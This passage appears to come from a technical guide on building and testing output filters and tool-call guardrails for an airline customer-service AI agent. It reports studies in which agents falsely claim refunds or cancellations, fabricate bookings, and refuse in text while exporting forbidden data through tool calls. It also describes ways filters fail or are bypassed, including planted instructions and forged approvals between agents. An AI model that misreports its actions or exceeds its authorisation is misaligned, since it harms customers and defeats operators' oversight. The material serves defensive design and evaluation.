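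The record needs the "no answer yet" entry because a timeout doesn't prove that the refund failed. The payment system may have made the refund before the timeout, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out. An agent that treats the timeout as a failure and tries again may refund the customer twice. To prevent this, developers usually give each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores a repeated request.

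The model also needs an accurate history to answer the customer's next question. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models completed 49% of the tasks when the history contained the true confirmation, and 38% when it contained a false error message stating that nothing had changed. A vague refusal is less misleading than that error message, so it may do less damage.

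In a second experiment, the agent had saved a wrong value. The models got 66% of the remaining entries right after a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% after a note without information. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The airline should therefore leave the refund call in the history and add a note about what the customer did and didn't read.

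### Claims about actions that never happened

An agent can also announce a refund it never made. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. In the airline conversations, the agents failed 393 of 1,797 tasks. The last message claimed success in 45% of those failures, or about one in ten of all airline conversations. Advani identified the claims mainly by their wording, so some may have accurately described one action that succeeded in a task where another failed.

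Language models used as judges were poor at spotting these cases. None had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full conversation and the task's requirements, because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple classifier that weighs words and word pairs reached 0.83 on new tasks.

Comparing the reply with the log of the agent's actions is more direct. In an example from *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a voice agent told a caller that it had cancelled a replacement bank card and ordered a new one, but the log contained one order and no cancellation. A program could have caught this by requiring a matching log entry for every action the reply mentions.

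Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that checks an agent's claims against records of its tool calls. The program that runs the tools creates a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as prices. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access. The model labels each claim in its reply with the receipt that supports it, and a checker compares the claim with the receipt. Basu tested the checker by inserting errors into correct replies. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, and took under 15 milliseconds per reply. Real errors may be harder to match to a receipt. Between 8% and 15% of replies also lacked the labels, depending on the model.

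Google Cloud's agent builder has a supervisor that checks for tool calls the agent should have made but didn't. The operator can hold the reply until the supervisor finishes or let the conversation continue while it checks.

### Places for a check within the agent

To prevent a wrong refund, the system must check the tool call before it runs. Checking a tool's result can also keep another passenger's details away from the model. If one agent sorts requests and another handles refunds, checking the messages between them can catch a false claim such as "A supervisor approved this" before the refund agent acts on it.

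The table compares three toolkits for building or protecting agents. Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit that AWS started.

| Place | OpenAI Agents SDK | NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Strands Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply | Blocks it after the last agent finishes | Blocks or edits it | Rewrites it or has the model try again |
| Tool call, before it runs | Blocks it or waits for a person's approval | Blocks undeclared tools and badly formed arguments | Blocks it, changes it or waits for approval |
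| Tool result | Replaces it or stops the agent | Blocks it if it is badly formed or matches no call | Rewrites it |
| Message between agents | No dedicated check | No dedicated check | The operator's own code can cancel the next agent before it starts |

The tool checks in the table all make the agent wait, but OpenAI's check on the user's message runs at the same time as the agent by default, so the agent may already have issued a refund by the time the check finds a problem. An airline should use the blocking setting instead. The Strands Agents manual shows how an operator can run a filter in shadow mode by attaching a check that only records its results.

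According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final reply, so in a chain of three, neither covers the middle agent. Tool checks cover functions that the operator defines, but not tools that OpenAI hosts or built-in tools for controlling a computer. OpenAI advises putting checks next to the tools that cause side effects.

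According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, the NeMo checks on tool calls and tool results in the table work only on an experimental engine that the operator has to switch on. If the operator misspells the name of a tool check, the software can fall back to the standard engine and run none of the tool checks, with only a warning in the log. The checks also test only the form of a call or result, not whether it is sensible. They would block a refund amount that wasn't a number, but would pass C$6,508.80 as readily as C$650.88 unless the operator had set a maximum. On the standard engine, operators can write their own checks for actions, which NVIDIA calls execution rails.

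In Strands Agents, a "deny" verdict can block a tool call before it runs but has no effect once the action is complete. If the check itself crashes, the whole run fails by default, but the operator can have the toolkit block only the tool call or let it through.

Checking tool calls before they run doesn't stop every unsafe one. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) ran 400 scenarios on each of four models. Without a check, the agents made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs. Checking each proposed call reduced this to 7.7%, and checking only the model's text reduced it to 8.1%, but the difference between the two checks could easily be chance. The text check could help only because it ran before the tools and could stop them. A filter on the final reply would have prevented none of these calls. The 33% reduction attributed to pre-call checks in the abstract comes from a version in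 which the agent could also revise its plan after a block.

### Tool results as evidence

A grounding check can use a tool result as evidence, just like a retrieved page. Suppose the customer asks about her travel credit, and at 14:02 the tool returns a balance of C$420 for her account. The agent drafts, "You have C$420 in your account, enough for your C$380 flight."

A program can check the balance without a model by comparing the amount, the currency and the account number with the tool result. It can check "enough" by subtracting the price of the flight from the balance, but only if the evidence includes that price. Whether she can use the credit on this flight depends on the fare rules, so checking that claim requires a retrieved page.

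The program has to compare each claim with the right result. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid citation and a valid log can still belong to a different claim, run or version of the source. If the agent looked up two customers' accounts, finding "420" somewhere in the results doesn't show that the number belongs to the customer named in the reply.

The result can also be out of date. Suppose the agent books the flight with her credit at 14:03, leaving her C$40. If it tells her at 14:04 that she has C$420, the reply still matches the earlier result. When a tool call changes the account, the application should immediately remove the old balance from the evidence and look up the new one. The new lookup may still return C$420, because some databases keep several copies that take a moment to update. If the result doesn't fit the record of completed actions,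 the application can wait and try again, or give the balance and the time it applies to.

A grounding check also passes false claims that a tool result supports. The notes in a booking might contain "full refund approved" because the customer typed it there. A web page can also contain false statements, or instructions aimed at the model. The operator should therefore decide which fields count as evidence, accepting the balance from the airline's accounting system but not text that outsiders can edit. NVIDIA's check on tool results wouldn't help here, because it doesn't examine their content or prove where they came from.

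An agent can create its own false evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent claimed to see a flight booking on a page it hadn't inspected, then added two flights with the status "confirmed" to a real calendar. If the agent later read that calendar to answer a question, a grounding check would find support for the booking there.

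### Replies that software reads

Sometimes another program reads the agent's reply. For example, the airline's website might need the reply in JSON, a text format that labels each value, to update the booking page. If the filter sends "I cannot help with that" instead, the website can't read it and may crash, or may repeat the request and cause a second refund.

The replacement for a blocked reply should therefore be valid JSON in a form that the program already handles:

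```
{
  "status": "blocked",
  "completed_actions": [
    {"action": "refund", "amount": 650.88, "currency": "CAD"}
  ],
  "safe_to_retry": false
}
```

Masking can cause the same problem. Replacing 650.88 with {AMOUNT} makes the whole text invalid JSON. Replacing it with 0 keeps the format valid, but the booking page will then show that the airline refunded nothing.

The toolkits report a block in different ways. OpenAI's SDK raises a specific type of error, which can include the state of the run, so the application can see which actions the agent had completed. Strands Agents' *strands.hooks.events* lists `guardrail_intervened` among the codes for why a reply ended. NVIDIA's experimental engine sends an error object if the reply is streaming, but otherwise sends the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." An operator whose software expects JSON has to convert that sentence into an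 error first.

### Links and markup

A reply can contain only acceptable words and still be dangerous to display. Chat windows often turn a model's reply into formatted text with links and images. If the reply contains code, the user's browser may run it. An image can leak data because the browser automatically contacts the image's address, which can include text from the conversation. Deleting the reply afterward doesn't prevent the leak, since the browser has already sent the request.

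*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the software security foundation OWASP, advises developers to trust a model's output no more than a user's input and to encode it for the place where it will appear. On a web page, the program replaces `<` with `&lt;` so that the browser displays the character instead of treating it as the start of an HTML tag. For a database, the program instead keeps the model's text separate from the command.

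An airline that wants bold text and links can't encode everything, so it can allow a few kinds of formatting and remove the rest, including images from other websites. The program should compare each link's actual destination with a list of approved sites, because a link labelled "Bereavement fares" can lead to any address. It should remove formatting and check links after converting the reply to web formatting, since the conversion can create links and images that weren't recognisable before. When streaming, it should hold back each link or image until it is complete.

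### What tests of final replies leave out

The tests of guard models and grounding checks in earlier sections mostly score text. Good results on these tests don't show whether a filter would prevent an unauthorised action, because the action may not appear in the reply.

A model can refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out through tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools and requests to misuse them. In one run, a model called tools to look up and export forbidden data while telling the user that it had to follow data protection rules. A filter that treats every refusal as safe would pass this reply. This still happened 219 times in roughly 5,800 runs where the models were explicitly told to check authorisation first. Blocking the forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted them just as often.

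The rate varies widely between studies. Verma and colleagues found only one case in 1,600 runs without a check, perhaps because they used newer models or different scenarios. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs of similar requests on five open models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in an ordinary chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The requests in the runs with tools also named specific tools, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

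Tests of single replies also miss harm that builds up over several turns. Suppose the agent can pay up to C$100 in compensation without approval. A customer complains about a delay, then a broken seat, then a lost bag, and receives C$90 each time. Every payment is under the limit and every reply is true, but the total is C$270. A filter that judges each message without the earlier conversation, as Uber's Persona Guardrail does, can't detect this. A rule can catch it by adding up the payments in the record of completed actions.

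Checking every tool call separately isn't enough either, because some risks develop over several steps. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard model inspects each call before it runs, and 17.5% of the unsafe cases it missed involved such risks. To test for these failures, the airline has to run whole conversations with test accounts and compare the final balances and bookings with what its rules allow.

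## Rules or classifiers: errors, costs and combinations

A rule that adds up an agent's payments can stop the agent from paying too much compensation, but the rule can't detect a polite reply that helps with fraud. For many faults between these extremes, an operator can use word and pattern rules, a classifier, or both. In the table, "classifiers" includes guard models and general language models given a written policy.

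| | Rules | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks | Few for exact items, many for common words | Depend on the threshold; most likely on sensitive subjects |
| False passes | Almost none for listed items, nearly all for other wording | Fewer when the wording varies, but no item is certain to be caught |
| Delay | Usually a few milliseconds at most | About 20 milliseconds to more than a second |
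| Cost per reply | Almost nothing | Up to about a cent for a large model |
| Explaining a decision | The log shows the matching term | A score, or a written reason that may be wrong |
| Changing the policy | Minutes | Minutes if the model reads the policy, otherwise retraining |
| Languages | Word lists need a version for each; number patterns mostly don't | One model covers many, but unevenly |
| Upkeep | New terms, spellings and exceptions | New labelled examples, and new tests after every model update |

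Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed filters against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. They describe rules as easy to interpret and needing little computing power, but weak against new attacks. They say language models used as filters detect more and can generate explanations for their verdicts, but need far more computing power.

Their experiments don't settle the comparison, because they mostly concern attacks in users' prompts and include no plain keyword filter. The one rule-based method they tested, SmoothLLM, has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and searches the answers for refusal phrases. One result relevant to output filters is that the guard model WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of a set of harmless but alarming questions when given only the question, and less than 5% when also given the reply.

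### The case for rules

Suppose the airline has stopped selling an insurance policy called SkyCover Plus, and its lawyers don't want the agent to mention it. Adding one line to a blocklist will stop every exact mention within minutes. The name may not have been in a classifier's training data, and the airline would have to run tests to find out how often the classifier misses it. The blocklist rule also gives the same result every time it checks the same text.

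Rules work best on items with a fixed format. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested filters on the descriptions and web addresses that accompany payments between software agents, not on replies. Regular expressions found nearly every e-mail address, bank account number, card number and US social security number, with no false matches. They found no personal names, because no pattern describes all names. Language software that recognises names from the surrounding grammar found only 55%, because web addresses have little grammar.

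A large, well-kept set of rules can also cover more than a short list. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, compared several checks on 300 proposed tool calls, such as commands to delete files:

| Check | Safe calls flagged | Dangerous calls missed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 regular expressions | 0% | 88.4% | 0.05 ms |
| AgentTrust, with 170 rules | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.72 ms |
| A language model, DeepSeek-V3 | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
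| AgentTrust and DeepSeek-V3 together | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |

The 170 rules flagged fewer safe calls than the language model and took about a thousandth of the time. But commands follow a strict syntax, unlike replies, and Yang developed the rules and the test cases together. On a second set of 630 calls, AgentTrust missed 6.4% of the dangerous ones after Yang had added rules for calls it first missed in that set. For an airline, 170 rules are unlikely to do nearly as well on conversation.

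### The case for classifiers

A classifier can recognise content that has no typical form. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) compared 48 regular expressions with a trained language model, again on documents rather than replies. The patterns were right 52.7% of the time and the model 95.0%. The gap was smaller for passwords and access keys, which often have a fixed form, with the patterns at 84% and the model at 96%. The patterns identified none of the confidential or medical documents. They also flagged placeholder keys in tutorials as real ones. Adding more patterns can't easily fix this error, because the difference lies in the surrounding text.

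Common words cause the same difficulty in conversation. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) measured how often two checks block harmless requests to a chatbot that has to keep a password secret. One is a substring check, which blocks any reply that contains the password and any request that contains "password" or "secret". The other has a language model read the request and the reply together.

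With GPT-4o-mini, the substring check blocked 2.4% of 1,000 everyday requests and the language model blocked 0.3%. On 59 harmless requests designed to look suspicious, such as a question about good ways to protect a password, the substring check blocked 14 and the language model blocked 1. Most of the substring check's mistakes came from words in the users' messages, so the result is evidence against blocking common words but doesn't show that searching replies for one exact secret is a bad idea. With the older GPT-3.5, the gap on everyday requests was much smaller (8.7% for the substring check and 6.5% for the language model), so a weak model can lose most of the advantage.

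A classifier's instructions matter as much as its model. Yang also tested NVIDIA's filtering software with DeepSeek-V3 as its judge, and it flagged 96.2% of the safe tool calls. The same model had flagged 7.5% with a different prompt. Yang attributes the failure to NVIDIA's check being designed for chatbots. Whatever the cause, an operator can't assume that a classifier's error rate in one setup will hold in another.

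### Tests on the same replies

Few experiments run word rules and classifiers on the same replies. Those described here test whether a reply refuses a request, not whether it breaks a company's policy. Safety researchers have to count refusals, and the quickest way is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A phrase list should work well for this, because models often refuse in stock phrases.

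*SORRY-Bench* (2024) has the largest comparison. Its authors labelled 7,040 replies to unsafe requests as refusing or helping, used 2,640 of them to train classifiers and tested on the other 4,400. They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa:

*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The times are for one run of the benchmark, which has 440 requests:

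| Check | Kappa | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 0.37 | about 0 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 | 13 s |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 13 s |
| BERT, a small encoder, trained on the labels | 0.75 | 4 s |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.79 | 260 s |
| Mistral with 7 billion parameters, trained on the labels | 0.81 | 11 s |

Llama Guard 2 did little better than the phrase list, probably because Meta trained it for a different task, detecting unsafe text. BERT is far smaller, but it was trained for the right task. These models are old now, but an airline could easily make the same mistake by using a general safety classifier to look for incorrect promises about refunds.

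The team also estimated that a run with GPT-4o could cost $3, or about 0.7 cents per reply. At that price, checking 100,000 replies would cost almost $700. Having GPT-4o write out its reasoning first took 20 minutes instead of about 4 and lowered the kappa to 0.75.

Three later papers compared a phrase list with a classifier before choosing one for their own experiments: *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026).

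| | Replies | List agrees with people | Classifier agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Replies to 450 prompts | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 200 | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 50 | 68% | 86% |

Nearly all the phrase lists' errors were missed refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, but its precision implies that it wrongly flagged only 4 of the other 106 replies. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, the list wrongly flagged none of the 25 other replies but found only 9 of 25 refusals, while the classifier found 21 and wrongly flagged 3. A match on a list of distinctive phrases is usually correct, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that a reply is not a refusal.

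Even a good list needs maintenance. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that its refusal pattern missed several replies because it expected a straight apostrophe, as in "can't", and the models used a curly one. The standard NFKC conversion doesn't change curly apostrophes to straight ones, so a filter needs a separate rule for them.

### When bad replies are rare

Test sets usually contain a much higher share of bad replies than real traffic. Suppose the airline sends 100,000 replies, of which 1% are bad. Its filter stops 95% of the bad replies and wrongly blocks 3.6% of the good ones, about the rates Uber's Persona Guardrail achieved on PAGE with its refined list of allowed intents. The filter stops 950 bad replies and 3,564 good ones, so only 21% of its blocks are right. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, 96% of its blocks would be right.

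In general, if a share *b* of replies is bad, the filter catches a share *r* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the good ones, then

*share of blocks that are right* = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| False-block rate | Bad replies stopped | Good replies blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 950 | 3,564 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 950 | 495 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 99 | 91% |

Catching more bad replies barely changes the share of blocks that are correct. Even if the first filter caught all 1,000 bad replies, only 22% of its blocks would be correct. The false-block rate affects this share much more because good replies outnumber bad ones 99 to 1.

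The airline can also run the filter only where bad replies are more common. If 5% of its replies about refunds are wrong, 58% of the refund replies that the same filter blocks will be wrong. A simple rule can pick out these replies by looking for words such as "refund" or "claim". The rule doesn't have to be precise, since a match only sends the reply to the filter.

### A threshold based on costs

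A filter that is usually wrong when it blocks can still be worth having if bad replies do enough damage. The comparison of costs that decides what to do during a filter outage also gives a threshold for single replies. Let *c*<sub>block</sub> be the cost of a false block, *c*<sub>pass</sub> the cost of a false pass, and *p* the probability that this particular reply is bad. Rearranging the comparison shows that blocking is cheaper when

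*p* > *c*<sub>block</sub> / (*c*<sub>block</sub> + *c*<sub>pass</sub>)

Suppose a blocked reply leads to a phone call that costs the airline C$10, and a wrong answer about refunds costs it C$200. The threshold is then 10/210, or about 0.05, so the filter should block a reply with a 6% chance of being wrong, even though 94 in 100 such replies are correct. If a wrong answer about baggage costs only C$30, the threshold for baggage replies is 10/40, or 0.25.

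If a false block costs 1 and a bad reply that reaches the user costs 20, sending all 100,000 replies unchecked, including 1,000 bad ones, costs 1,000 × 20 = 20,000. The filter that is right in 21% of its blocks catches 950 bad replies, misses 50 and blocks 3,564 good ones. Its errors cost 50 × 20 + 3,564 = 4,564, about 77% less than sending everything unchecked. The filter would raise the total cost only if a bad reply cost less than about 3.75 times as much as a false block (3,564/950).

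The formula requires a calibrated probability, so using 0.05 as the threshold for a raw score can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, the guard model was trained on data with a far higher share of violations than live traffic, and the real odds of a violation were 1/99 of the odds implied by the score. A real probability of 1/21 means odds of 1 to 20, so the score has to imply odds of 99/20, or 4.95 to 1. The threshold should therefore be 4.95/5.95, or about 0.83.

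The operator can check calibration by sorting labelled live replies into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share of replies that people marked as bad. The average gap, weighted by the number of replies in each band, is the expected calibration error. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), which tests filters on users' prompts, reports an error of 0.13 for one small classifier, which is more than twice a threshold of 0.05.

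The operator can use the share of a rule's matches that are bad in place of a score, which rules don't produce. In the earlier blocklist example, one word matched about 3 unsafe texts and 2 safe ones, so about 60% of its matches were unsafe. Another matched 3 unsafe texts and nearly 150 safe ones, so about 2% were unsafe. With a threshold of 5%, only the first word belongs on the list.

### Joining two filters with "or" or "and"

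An operator with two filters can block a reply if either one objects ("or") or only if both do ("and"). Suppose that, among the same 100,000 replies, the rules catch half of the bad ones and wrongly block 1% of the good ones. A classifier catches 90% and wrongly blocks 2%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| | Bad replies passed | Good replies blocked | Total cost at 1 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
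| Rules only | 500 | 990 | 10,990 |
| Classifier only | 100 | 1,980 | 3,980 |
| Rules "or" classifier | 50 | 2,950 | 3,950 |
| Rules "and" classifier | 550 | 20 | 11,020 |

Joining the filters with "or" can't reduce false blocks and nearly always adds some, because the second filter blocks some good replies that the first would pass. Joining them with "and" has the same effect on false passes, because a bad reply gets through if either filter misses it. In this example, adding the rules with "or" halves the number of bad replies that get through but hardly lowers the total cost. If the classifier already caught every bad reply that the rules catch, adding the rules would only increase false blocks.

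Yang combined AgentTrust with a language model so that the system blocks whatever the rules block and otherwise uses the more severe of the two verdicts. On the 300 tool calls, the share of dangerous calls missed fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the share of safe calls flagged rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

Accuracy over all verdicts also fell, from 95.4% to 90.5% on the larger set. Yang's explanation that safe calls outnumbered dangerous ones doesn't fit this set, which contained 344 dangerous calls and 188 safe ones. Most of the loss must come from the 98 calls that deserved a warning, which the language model evidently treated as more dangerous than they were. In a pilot, Yang consulted the model only when the rules returned a doubtful verdict. This kept about 80% of the reduction in missed calls with about 30% of the added false alarms.

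Blocking a reply only when both the rule and the classifier flag it works well if the rule is broad and the classifier is good at context. For example, a blocklist match on "ass" could send the reply to a classifier, which would pass an apology that quotes another customer's insult. The classifier runs only on matches, so it adds little computation. Requiring both would be a mistake for payment card numbers, because the pattern is already reliable and the classifier could only add errors by letting real card numbers through.

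The operator can also choose the method by type of item. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, 2026) compares four ways of removing personal data from prompts. It recommends using language software to find names and regular expressions to find structured items, such as phone numbers. The slowest of the four added about 37 milliseconds, or 0.41%, to a typical model call of 9.1 seconds. All four also use an exact match to remove the name of the person the application is dealing with, because the application already knows that name. An airline could adapt this for replies by using the booking to distinguish the customer's name from other passengers' names.

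### Cheap checks first

Putting rules in front of a classifier saves little computation if the rules can only block replies. In the example above, the rules block 1,490 of the 100,000 replies, so the classifier still has to check 98.5% of them. To save more, the first check must also be able to clear replies so that they skip the classifier, as Anthropic's linear probe does. A word list can't do this safely, because most bad replies contain no listed word.

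*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a three-stage filter for users' prompts. Regular expressions first check for known signs of attack. A small classifier running on a CPU then blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and passes those below 0.35. A larger model running on a GPU classifies the rest. An airline with a threshold of 0.05 would have to lower the range of scores sent to the larger model, because a reply with a 20% chance of being wrong would otherwise pass without that check.

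In a two-stage filter, the average time per reply is the first check's time plus the second's time multiplied by the share of replies sent on to it. If GLiGuard (26 milliseconds, as given earlier) sends one reply in ten on to Qwen3Guard (426 milliseconds), the average is 26 + 0.1 × 426, or about 69 milliseconds, but the replies that go through both checks take 452 milliseconds. Bad replies that the first check clears never reach the second, so if the first clears 5% of them, the whole filter can't catch more than 95%.

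How wide the middle band should be depends on what a review costs. Suppose a review costs *c*<sub>review</sub> and always gives the right answer. Reviewing is then the cheapest option when

*c*<sub>review</sub> / *c*<sub>pass</sub> < *p* < 1 − *c*<sub>review</sub> / *c*<sub>block</sub>

If a false block costs 1, a false pass 20 and a review 0.2, the filter should pass replies whose probability of being bad is below 0.01, block those above 0.80 and send the rest for review. If a review costs 0.96 or more, no reply is worth reviewing. Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range worth reviewing.

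### The Jev study

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested a filter of this kind. Jev is a model that takes a developer's question and returns a probability instead of text. They put it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, and sent in 970 prompts from public test sets, 720 labeled harmful and 250 labeled safe.

The simpler filter blocked any prompt that Jev scored at 0.50 or higher. The tiered filter blocked prompts at 0.90 or higher and passed those below 0.30 without further checks. For prompts in between, the language model wrote a reply, and the filter blocked the reply if Jev scored it at 0.50 or higher.

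| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Replies reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0 |
| Single threshold of 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 0 |
| Tiered | 5.6% | 4.0% | 79 |
| Tiered, without reviewing replies | 6.5% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Single threshold of 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0 |

Reviewing replies let some good answers reach the user. Jev scored the question "What is suicide?" at 0.59, so the simpler filter blocked it, but the reply scored only 0.03 and the tiered filter delivered it. Overall, though, the review had little effect. It blocked 13 replies, and one author who read them found only 7 harmful. Jev scored each reply without the question, which probably made the scores less accurate.

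The last row is the strongest evidence against the tiered design. Raising the single threshold to 0.765 led to the same share of refused safe prompts as the tiered filter and let fewer harmful ones through. With better thresholds, the tiered filter did slightly better than the single threshold, answering 3.9% of harmful prompts and reviewing 3.0% of all replies. But Cognetti and Krishnamachari had chosen those thresholds on the same prompts they used for the test. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the best tiered filter didn't review any replies and performed the same as a single threshold. Both refused 14% of the safe prompts, although the limit during tuning had been 10%.

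This study mainly tests the filtering of prompts, and its evidence on replies is limited to 13 blocks. Almost three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, and a larger model would have refused many of them itself. Some replies counted as "answered" were harmless. In a sample of 40 answers to harmful prompts, 6 were safe. The study itself used a list of 14 phrases to detect refusals, and the list misclassified a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties.

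A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* found that only 23% of the errors made by two of its classifiers overlapped. But decision models such as Jev are wrong "in the same places" as language models when they grade answers, according to the subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). On six sets of grading tasks in that paper, asking Jev first and the best language model only in doubtful cases cost 16% to 48% as much as using that language model for everything, and was 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points less accurate. The saving may be worth the lost accuracy, but an operator shouldn't expect the combination to be more accurate than the better of its two models.

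### Testing before and after release

Before release, the operator should set aside labelled replies that nobody looks at while writing rules or choosing thresholds. This matters as much for rules as for classifiers. AgentTrust's accuracy on its own 300 cases rose from 44% with 22 rules to 94% with 68, but its author could see the cases while adding rules. All replies from one conversation should go into either the test set or the tuning set, or near-copies of the test replies will end up in the tuning set. The operator also needs separate results for each language and for important topics such as refunds, since a good average can hide a bad result for one of them.

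A second, permanent set can contain past mistakes. For a rule about passwords, it would include "We will never ask for your password", which has to pass, and "I'll need your password to continue", which has to be blocked. A program can test the list against the whole set after every edit.

Shadow mode then shows how the filter behaves on real traffic. To compare a new filter with the current one, people need to label only the replies on which the two disagree, because on all others both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the new filter blocks 200 replies that the current one passes, 60 of them bad, and passes 400 that the current one blocks, 10 of them bad. The new filter stops 50 more bad replies and blocks 250 fewer good ones, and the airline can find this out by labeling 600 replies instead of 100,000.

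Bad replies that both filters miss don't show up as disagreements, so people also have to label replies that passed. This is difficult because bad ones are rare. In the base-rate example, the filter passes 95,486 replies, of which 50 are bad, so a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain at most one. Even if a sample of *n* replies contains no bad ones, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 1,000 replies, that is 0.3%, or about 286 bad replies among those that passed. The filter might then be catching only 77% of bad replies instead of 95%.

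The operator can find missed bad replies more efficiently by labelling more of the replies that scored just below the threshold. If the airline labels a random 500 of the 5,000 highest-scoring replies that passed and finds 4 bad ones, it can estimate that there are about 40 in that group. It still needs to label some of the rest, because the classifier can give a bad reply a low score. If the filter is a rule that doesn't produce scores, the operator can use a classifier to choose which passed replies people should read.

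Labellers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of good replies as bad, they will count about 10 good replies as false passes in a sample of 1,000 passed replies, which is far more than the real number of false passes. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, two people agreed on only 90.5% of replies, even on the simple question of whether each one was a refusal. A second person should therefore check every passed reply that the first marks as bad.

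Shadow mode also can't show how customers react to being blocked. They may rephrase the question, call the airline or give up, and the agent's later replies will change too. The airline can find this out by first switching the filter on for a small share of conversations. After full release, the airline should keep labelling samples of blocked and passed replies, and run the set-aside test on a fixed schedule, since the filter's provider may change the underlying model.
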